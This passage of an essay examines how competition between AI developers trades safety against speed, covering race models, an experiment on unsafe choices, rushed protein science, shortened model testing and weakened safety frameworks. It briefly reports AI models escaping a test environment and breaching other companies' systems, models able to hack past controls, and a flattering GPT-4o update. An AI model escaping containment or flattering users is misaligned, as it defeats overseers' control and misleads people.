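In these models, all companies agree on how dangerous the technology is. Real companies disagree, and a leading company that believes it has chosen a safety level of 0.8 may have chosen 0.5. The formulas include nothing that would correct this mistake. The models also treat each company as a single person with one set of values.

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, more safety always reduces speed, and at a fixed rate. Some safety work doesn't fit this pattern. An AI model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so a company has a reason to do this work even in a close race. The formulas apply better to precautions that only cause delay, such as another three months of testing before a release.

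The models also usually fix the number of competitors, so they leave out the decision that mattered most to the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was whether to enter the race at all. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would let countries stay out, as most countries have done with nuclear weapons.

The models also usually have one race with one finish. Han and colleagues point out that AGI would need solutions to many separate problems, which developers might solve at different times. AI companies compete in a series of launches, and the survivors would learn something from a disaster short of catastrophe. D is fixed in the original formula, but recursive self-improvement could make a lead grow.

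People may not behave as the formulas predict, even when their payoffs match the model's exactly. Laboratory experiments can test that, but they can't measure D and e for real companies. The model's results are very sensitive to both. If the lead is between 0.1 and 0.3 and enmity is between 0.25 and 0.8, the leader's chance of causing a disaster could be anything from zero to 88%.

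## What experiments show about competition and care

The race models predict what people will do if they follow their interests or copy whoever earns more. Fernández Domingos and Han tested these predictions by paying people to play a game close to Han and colleagues' model. Older evidence comes from contests without a safety choice, role-playing games about AI, and biologists who race to publish.

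### A race between pairs of strangers

The experiment, published in July 2026, ran online. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Each played a company competing with another participant's company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the average race lasted nine rounds.

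Unsafe development also earned more points each round. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6. At the end, whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

The danger came at the finish. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers ran no risk at all. With these rules, a player would earn the following number of points on average:

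| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against a rival who is always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the two higher caps, players do much better if both stay Safe. But a little Unsafe play is very tempting, because a single Unsafe move in nine rounds beats a rival who always chooses Safe by half a step. Even under the 90% cap, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises average earnings from 59 to 99.

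Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results. They expected people to choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both caps. A winner who chose Unsafe at that rate had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything under the 60% cap, and a one-in-two chance under the 90% cap.

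The researchers added the 10% cap after the first results surprised them. Participants in that group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. However, 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

The findings behind the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* came from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, which estimated what made someone choose Unsafe in the next round. The researchers chose these analyses after seeing the main results, which makes the findings more likely to be flukes.

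The rival's last move had the clearest influence. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high (an estimated coefficient of about 0.61). Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. If there were no real effect, the probability of a result this strong (the p-value) would be 0.002.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant at the 0.05 level when the analysis included the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048), and not significant without it (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. In simpler analyses, which estimated one effect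 of position for all players, leaders also chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, but this follows from the rules. Both players play the same number of rounds and an Unsafe move is always half a step longer, so whoever chooses Unsafe more often must win. This link also makes it hard to measure how falling behind affects players' choices. People who simply like Unsafe tend to be ahead, which could hide some of the pressure on those who are behind, so the true effect may be larger than the estimate.

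The title's claim is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The experiment better supports the idea that people stop being careful when a rival does, though this finding is less secure than its p-value of 0.002 implies. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs, the effect of the rival's move was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The effect of race position also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064).

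The experiment also cannot show that competition itself makes people careless, because everyone in it had a rival and competed for the same prize. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure rather than only on individual risk. To test that, they would need to vary the pressure, for instance by letting some people develop alone or giving the runner-up 80 points.

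In a new version of the evolutionary model, Unsafe play almost disappears under the 90% cap if players strongly imitate those who earn more, but real participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The model came closest to the data when imitation was weak and players often changed strategy at random.

### Leaders and followers in other contests

Older experiments support the idea that people take risks when they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several, including Eriksen and Kvaløy's *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (2014), as evidence that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward. For example, a football team that is a goal down near the end of a match has little to lose by sending its goalkeeper forward.

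Whether the leader should gamble too depends partly on whether both gambles would succeed or fail together. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied contests in which two people each chose between a safe and a risky strategy. They showed that the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on how closely the risky outcomes are correlated. Their participants mostly chose as the theory predicted.

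Suppose a gamble changes a player's score by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation equal to the lead. If only the follower gambles, the follower wins 16% of the time. If both gamble independently, the follower's chance rises to 24%, so the leader should not gamble. But if the outcomes are perfectly correlated, a leader who copies the follower can't lose. AI companies use similar methods, so a shortcut that works for one will often work for another. A company that is ahead may therefore protect its lead by copying a rival's shortcut.

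Experiments on patent races measure how much people invest rather than how much risk they take, and their results are different. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a theory of races with several stages. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and they did not come to dominate as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support. In a later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players who were level invested the most, followers invested the least, and leaders were in between.

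These results are consistent with the experiments on risk. A follower who is unlikely to win may be unwilling to spend more money but happy to take a gamble that has no downside unless it succeeds. Unsafe development in the 2026 experiment was such a gamble, since it required no extra effort and could hurt only a player who caught up. An AI company that falls behind could therefore both spend less and take less care. The patent experiments also suggest that companies compete hardest when they are level, as Aghion and colleagues argued from the records of British firms.

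### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* includes governments, alliances and arguments within a company, which a game between two strangers leaves out. Participants run governments such as those of the United States and China, or companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, as they try to develop extremely powerful AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed the game so that decision-makers could test their assumptions, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured game, with cards and dice, the following year.

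*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what facilitators learned from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. They found that races between players were destabilising, that the interests of companies and their governments were hard to align, and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. An independent party gathered these lessons through structured interviews with the three lead facilitators.

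The games can't validate the fear that runaway competition will lead people to adopt unsafe technology recklessly, although Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presented them as doing so. The designers decided how dangerous AI would be and what cooperation could achieve, so it isn't surprising that cooperation turned out to be crucial. No comparison group played without a race, and the evidence consists of the facilitators' recollections and opinions. Players also know that they can play again after a catastrophe in the game.

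Role-playing is more useful for finding possibilities that a formula leaves out. For example, a company can resist its own government in a role-playing exercise, but not in a model that treats a country as a single player. The exercise doesn't establish whether real companies would do so.

### Biologists who race to publish

The best evidence from outside laboratory experiments comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They typically grow a crystal of the protein, collect X-ray data from it, and build a model of the structure that fits the data. They then deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores the quality of every structure. Economists can use these scores to see how well scientists did their work without having to judge how important it was.

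Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to study whether competition makes scientists rush. They first estimated how promising each protein had looked at the start by predicting how many citations its structure would receive. The predictions used only facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

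Scientists competed more over the most promising proteins and studied them less carefully. About 6% of the least promising proteins were in a recorded race between teams, and the figure was nearly 4 percentage points higher for the most promising. Scientists usually took about 21 months to go from collecting data to depositing a structure, but they were about two and a half months faster with the most promising proteins. The quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

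When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap in quality was still about 0.5 standard deviations, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because careless scientists are drawn to famous problems. The difference in time was no longer significant in this comparison. Allowing for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth, so little of it seems to arise because promising proteins are harder to work with.

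For a stronger test, Hill and Stein turned to structural genomics groups, which governments funded to solve a wide variety of structures and which cared less about winning races. These groups published papers about only 19% of their structures, while other scientists published on 83%. On the least promising proteins, both groups did work of similar quality. As the proteins became more promising, quality fell in both groups, but it fell much further among the other scientists, who had stronger reasons to race. Those scientists also spent less time on the more promising proteins, while the genomics groups spent slightly more.

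Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the groups to competition, which they estimate shortened work on the most promising proteins by more than four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The most intuitive measure of quality is the finest detail visible in the data, and on that measure the loss is roughly 0.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The average structure shows detail down to 2.2 ångströms, and designing drugs usually requires 2.5 or finer, so the loss can make a structure useless for drug design.

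The comparison is imperfect because the genomics groups worked on simpler proteins and their scientists had chosen a different kind of job. These groups also deposited structures about a year sooner on average, mostly because they rarely wrote a paper first, so the time between data and deposit is a crude measure of care. But if competition didn't cause the results, something else would have to lower quality on promising proteins mainly among the scientists who race.

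Hill and Stein also ran an experiment. They asked scientists to imagine a project and randomly varied the chance that another team was doing the same work. The 309 structural biologists who answered, about a tenth of those invited, planned to spend 17 months on a project with little competition and 11 months on one with a likely rival. Their score for checks before submission, such as repeating key experiments, fell by only 3.4%. Perhaps they would have saved time mostly by working harder or putting other projects aside. They may also have been reluctant to admit they would skip checks. In all, more than 8,000 scientists across ten fields answered the same questions, and competition shortened the time they planned to spend in every field.

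The same survey suggests that scientists may fear more competition than they face. Respondents put the chance that another team was working on a very similar project at 57% for a moderately important project and 72% for a very important one, but recorded races involve only about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the records miss teams that gave up. Still, scientists work in secret and have to guess whether they have rivals, so they can hurry just as much when they are wrong as when they are right.

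*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) reports that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations, far less than the near-total loss that Merton's account of scientific credit suggests. Scientists seem to rush even when finishing second means only modestly less credit.

Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding this. If a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left that team to finish the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and scientists became secretive about their projects. More recently, some journals have promised to treat papers that come second like those that come first, which reduces the reward for hurrying.

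### What carries over to AI companies

The biologists had their careers at stake and still appear to have sacrificed quality for speed, which makes it harder to dismiss the 2026 experiment for its small stakes. But larger stakes can also weaken the temptation to rush. An AI company with billions of dollars can also respond to a rival by buying more computing power or hiring more people, which the participants in the experiment could not do. And a company that could lose its whole business in an accident has more reason to be careful than someone who could lose £2.

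Participants in the experiment decided alone and had two minutes for each choice. At an AI company, engineers, lawyers, safety staff and executives may all have a say in a release, so a careful person has more chances to object. But the ordinary biology laboratories rushed too, even though their papers had about seven authors on average.

Reputation should also make companies more careful than anonymous strangers who will never meet again, since a developer whose model causes a scandal may lose customers for years. The biologists had reputations too, and anyone could look up the quality scores of their structures, but public scores evidently aren't enough if people reward being first more than they punish poor work. Outsiders often can't see how much testing an AI company skipped, so reputation may protect better against visible failures than against hidden ones.

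Companies usually don't know much about each other's precautions. In the experiment, each player saw the other's latest choice, progress and accumulated risk, and the strongest result was that people copied what they saw. An AI company can see that a competitor has released a model quickly, but it may not know whether the competitor cut testing short or tested more efficiently. If it assumes the worst, it may respond to carelessness that never happened. Reliable information about safety work could prevent that mistake, but it would also reveal real carelessness, which others might copy.

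None of these studies includes courts, fines or a regulator that can stop a release. The 60% and 90% caps were both severe penalties, and participants may not have worked out what they meant, so the equal results under the two caps don't show that heavier penalties are ineffective. The experiment also gives little evidence about the effect of introducing a penalty where there was none before. Players could lose only what they had earned in the race, much as shareholders can lose only what they invested.

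The largest difference between the experiment and the AI race is who gets hurt. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, and coming second was safe. If an AI company causes a disaster, its rivals and the public may suffer as much as it does. People might take more care if they could hurt others, or less if others would suffer most of the harm. Fernández Domingos and Han did not test this, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

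Damage from haste in structural biology is also easier to repair. Hill and Stein found that later, better versions of the same structures recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. The first improvement took three years on average, and they estimated that the repeated work had cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Developers can also repair many faults in AI models by releasing a better version, but this works only if an accident leaves someone able to fix it.

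## How AI companies have traded safety against speed

No public archive rates how carefully AI companies test their models, as one does for the quality of biologists' protein structures. Outsiders learn about haste mainly from employees who talk to journalists, from the companies' replies and from their published policies. According to this evidence, companies have shortened tests, moved people and computing power away from safety work, published safety reports late and weakened their promises. It is harder to establish that pressure from rivals caused these changes.

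### Shorter tests

The best-documented case is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The company had promised the White House a year earlier that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply its new procedure for catastrophic risks. Testers did the work in a single week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set, according to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. One of the newspaper's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

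OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process". A member of its Preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week had been enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed and lined up human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with executives that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which had already been tested, if the tests found anything alarming. But the advisers who reviewed the results knew in advance that they would have little time to study them. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

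A year later, OpenAI's testers complained again, this time that they had been given only days to test a new model, o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious. The outside evaluator METR also said it had examined o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools, and that more effort would probably have revealed stronger abilities (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*).

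Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said automation had let the company balance speed and thoroughness. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published the same month, explained that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep pace.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on whether automation works. Suppose testers need 30 days on average to find a certain dangerous behaviour, and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking. The chance of finding it within t days is

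1 − exp(−t/30).

Six months of testing would almost certainly find the problem, but a week would find it only 21% of the time. If automation made the testers ten times as fast, a week would be enough 90% of the time. Automation would not help if only a skilled person could find the problem.

Some of the complaints concerned testing that is hard to automate. To learn how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers may have to train it further on specialised data and bring in outside experts. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested an unfinished version of a model rather than the one it released. The company said the two were nearly identical.

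By 2026, testing itself had become dangerous. That summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Delaying a release doesn't prevent accidents like these, because they happen during development.

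### Staff and computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to prevent existential risks from far more advanced AI, and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI moved the team's work to other parts of the company.

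In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The spokesperson said separate research leaders covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and all reported to the head of safety. The newspaper had described a similar arrangement, and nobody appeared to have lost a job, so the dispute is mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

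Constantin worried that no single team now saw all the risks together. This matters because the risks are connected. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that a model able to hack past the company's controls could also undermine its defences against every other danger. But a specialist in biology may do better work beside other biologists, so the reorganisation alone doesn't show that OpenAI cares less about safety.

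Computing power is easier to compare, because a company can't use a chip for a safety check and for research at the same time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its more capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company that spends $100 million on running models would need about another $20 million to monitor them. A competitor that skipped monitoring could spend that money on more research.

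### Late safety reports

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon made it available to the public for free. Google told TechCrunch that it had not yet published a model card, a short safety report, because the release was experimental. It published the model's first card about three weeks after the experimental release. Critics were not satisfied, partly because the card contained little detail about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

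Google may have completed its safety tests before the March 2025 release, but nobody outside the company could check whether it had, or how thorough the tests were, until it published the results. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks the same month. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish safety information by the time they release a new frontier model, so a delay like the one in March 2025 could now break the law.

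Competition can also make safety reports less informative, because competitors read them too and may use a detailed account of how a model does AI research to build a better one. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to METR's assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on the danger that its models might pursue unintended goals in high-stakes work, but even a report that long can leave out the facts an outsider most needs.

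### What safety frameworks say about rivals

A safety framework is a company's published policy on the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company continues training or releases it. Laws in California, New York and the European Union build on these frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But the frameworks began as voluntary promises, and several companies allow themselves to depart from them if competitors are less careful.

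Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first policies of its kind, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer, it required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The original policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

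In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind went further in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and said its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them, even if no competitor had released anything dangerous.

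In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of risk, but it must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

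OpenAI had also made an earlier promise about competitors. If a careful project came close to building AGI first, the company's charter committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI would thus have a reason to stop competing with a careful rival, but permission to take fewer precautions if a rival were careless.

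With version 3.0 of its safety policy, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

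The new policy added other obligations, including regular risk reports and outside reviews. According to TIME, Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be more cautious when it is further ahead. But the promise to delay is weakest when several companies are nearly level, because each can reasonably deny that it is the leader. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

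Clauses like OpenAI's let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard. Suppose three companies have safeguards worth 90, 80 and 30 on some scale, and all use OpenAI's wording. If the other conditions are met, the clause allows the first two to drop to just above 30, even though neither thinks 30 is enough. It doesn't allow them to go below 30 unless the third company does first.

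The companies' best argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little when criminals can use another company's model. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a major cyberattack, and a second raises it only to 11%, because most attackers already have what they need. The second company could spend heavily on safeguards and lose customers, yet reduce the risk by only one point. But if four companies, including this one, reason this way and each adds a point, the risk rises from 10% to 14%. Each increase is small enough to seem harmless, like each bean that Glover's bandits stole.

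The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a company loses control of its own model, it makes little difference that a competitor's model was also unsafe. If five companies each run an independent 10% risk of such an accident, the chance of at least one is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). OpenAI's clause still covers all three of the company's main risk categories, including AI self-improvement, which carries a risk of losing control. The clause's condition about overall risk should rule out most reductions there, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

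Applying the clause fairly also requires knowing how careful a competitor is, and companies often have to guess this. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation protects against wrong guesses better than Google's looser wording. Because OpenAI must announce any change, outsiders could at least challenge its evidence.

A company can also change its framework without using the clause. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of any model that reached the highest danger level, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity and that it was rewriting the framework. It set stricter security rules and let the Astra work that met them continue, while much of the rest stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the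 threshold. OpenAI thus had to settle the details of its strictest standard when a delay would hurt the company most.

Laws can set a minimum standard that a company must meet even if its competitors are careless. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet legal requirements. Its separate Preparedness Framework sets out practices that may go beyond the law. The clause about rivals is in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI can use it to relax only its voluntary practices.

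### Safeguards that cost something

Companies have sometimes accepted a worse product for safety. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

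Moonshot had a good reason to act during training. It made the model's weights public in November, and anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Removing knowledge is more durable than training a model to refuse, though a determined user could try to teach it the knowledge again. Moonshot gave up little, because the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and most customers don't choose a model for its ability to attack computers. Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. The case shows that a company chasing the leaders can still take some precautions, at least when they do little harm to its position in the market.

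OpenAI also held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features in 2024 to continue its safety work, and said that its new security rules of 2026 had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These decisions suggest that companies sometimes choose caution despite competition.

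### What experts fear from competition

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists to judge 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Following the Delphi method, the specialists answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states racing for an advantage become more likely to release unsafe AI.

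The experts rated the risk from competition at 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If companies and governments added no further safeguards, the experts put the chance that competition would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, they put it at 7%.

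That was one of the largest reductions in the study. The experts may have thought races were easier to control than other dangers, or the risk may have fallen further because it started higher. Saeri and colleagues did not define the measures in detail, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another modest reporting rules.

The 16.6% figure covers any catastrophe caused by an AI race, which could mean not only a million deaths but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. The study's risks overlap, since a race does most of its harm by making other disasters more likely, such as a cyberattack with a badly tested model. Adding the percentages would therefore count some disasters twice.

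The experts were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and they rated only the risks they said they knew about. People who study a danger may worry about it more than others. Many of the study's contributors served on the panel, and the contributors include The Anh Han and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had both published warnings about AI races. The experts may be right, but the survey is not fully independent of the earlier models and arguments that predicted trouble.

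### Did rivals cause the haste?

How much haste competition causes depends on how often companies would have hurried without it. For example, if companies cut their tests short in 80 of every 100 launches, and would have done so in 50 without a rival, competition explains 30 of the 80 cases, or 38%. If they would have done so in only 10, it explains 88%. Reports of shortened tests can help establish how often companies hurry, but not how often they would have hurried without competition.

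Hill and Stein could compare racing biologists with groups that had less reason to race, but AI research has no such comparison group at the frontier. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, say competitive pressure amplifies every other risk. They also reproduce grades that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, gave seven developers in 2025. None scored above a D for preparing for existential risks. Since all seven were competing, we can't tell from the grades whether they neglected the problem because of their rivals or because nobody yet knew how to solve it.

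OpenAI's tight schedule for testing GPT-4o has several possible explanations. The company launched the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it had a competitor in mind. But many employees expected the model to pass its tests, so confidence could also explain the schedule. Poor management could too, since the team was using a new procedure and later said it was rethinking the whole process. These explanations can all be true, since a confident company with a badly planned schedule has more reason to keep its launch date if a rival is about to announce something.

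More time would not have prevented every bad launch. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and soon withdrew it. OpenAI explained that its tests had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but the company had been measuring the wrong things. It didn't mention competitors, though it had little reason to disclose any influence they had on its decision.

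Some changes to safety policies have little visible connection with rivals. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through other rules. OpenAI also reportedly broke up its Preparedness team, supposedly as part of streamlining before selling shares to the public, which suggests pressure from investors rather than competitors.

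The published cases are also a biased sample. Employees at OpenAI have often talked to journalists, while much less is known about testing at xAI or DeepSeek. A company may look careful only because nobody has complained in public. Careful launches rarely make the news, so counting scandals would exaggerate how often companies rush.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is the clearest evidence that competition can weaken a safety policy, because the company named competition as a reason. The evidence is not conclusive, since blaming competitors is less embarrassing than admitting that a promise had become expensive to keep, and blaming weak regulation supports Anthropic's campaign for new laws. But the explanation fits the company's incentives, because a pause would have lost it customers whatever its leaders privately wanted.

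A better test would compare launches within one company. If OpenAI planned six weeks of testing for each of 20 models and regularly cut it to three when a competitor was about to release something, general overconfidence or bad management would be a poor explanation, because both would shorten testing before the other launches too. The comparison would require the planned and actual dates of each test, and records of what managers knew about their rivals at the time. Most of those records are inside the companies.

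## Attempts to slow the race and to compete on safety

People who build advanced AI have proposed two ways to stop competition from making the technology more dangerous. One is to compete on safety, so that careful companies win staff and customers from careless ones. Anthropic has argued for this since its founding. The other is for companies to agree to slow down together. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, persuaded several competitors to endorse this idea, at least in words.

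### The race to the top

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes several ways Anthropic's "race to the top" could work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may match its practices to attract the same people. Detailed public risk reports can also help outsiders supervise the whole industry.

His most specific evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. He writes that after a few of them do, those companies almost always "become much more interested in" that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

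This would work when a practice costs a company less than losing researchers to a competitor that has it. To use invented figures, suppose the practice costs $50 million a year, and a company without it loses ten researchers a year, each worth $8 million. The company loses $80 million, so it should copy the practice. Once both companies have the practice, it no longer helps either of them recruit, but a company that dropped it would lose people. If the practice costs $500 million, perhaps because it delays a release by months, the company will accept losing the researchers instead.

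Competition for recruits best encourages safety practices that are easy to adopt and easy to see. A candidate can read a company's safety policy before accepting a job, but usually can't find out whether the company tested its last model for a week or a month.

Another weakness is that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises this worry in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), though he thinks the effect is usually good. Candidates may also have reasons they don't mention, such as valuable shares or the chance to work on the best models.

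Safety frameworks are probably the best example of a practice that spread from Anthropic to its competitors. But governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so recruits were not the only reason competitors adopted them.

The same documents suggest that weaker standards can also spread. OpenAI added its clause about careless competitors six months after Anthropic widened its own. Nobody has shown that OpenAI copied the idea, but a company that watches its competitors' policies can learn from their loopholes as well as their safeguards.

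Amodei admits that a leader pulling others up also speeds up the field. But he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record justifies the strategy overall. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He thinks Anthropic draws other companies into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards a standard of safety that he considers far too low.

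Amodei also says that a company can raise standards without leading, though with less influence. That makes leading harder to justify, because its only benefit is the extra influence, which has to outweigh the extra haste.

### Why an agreement needs verification

Competition on safety gives companies little reason to take precautions that mainly slow them down. Companies need some assurance that their competitors will wait too before they take those precautions. How much assurance they need depends on what they expect to gain by breaking an agreement.

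Take two equal companies that each choose whether to go slow or fast. The numbers are invented and show how good each result is for the company making the choice:

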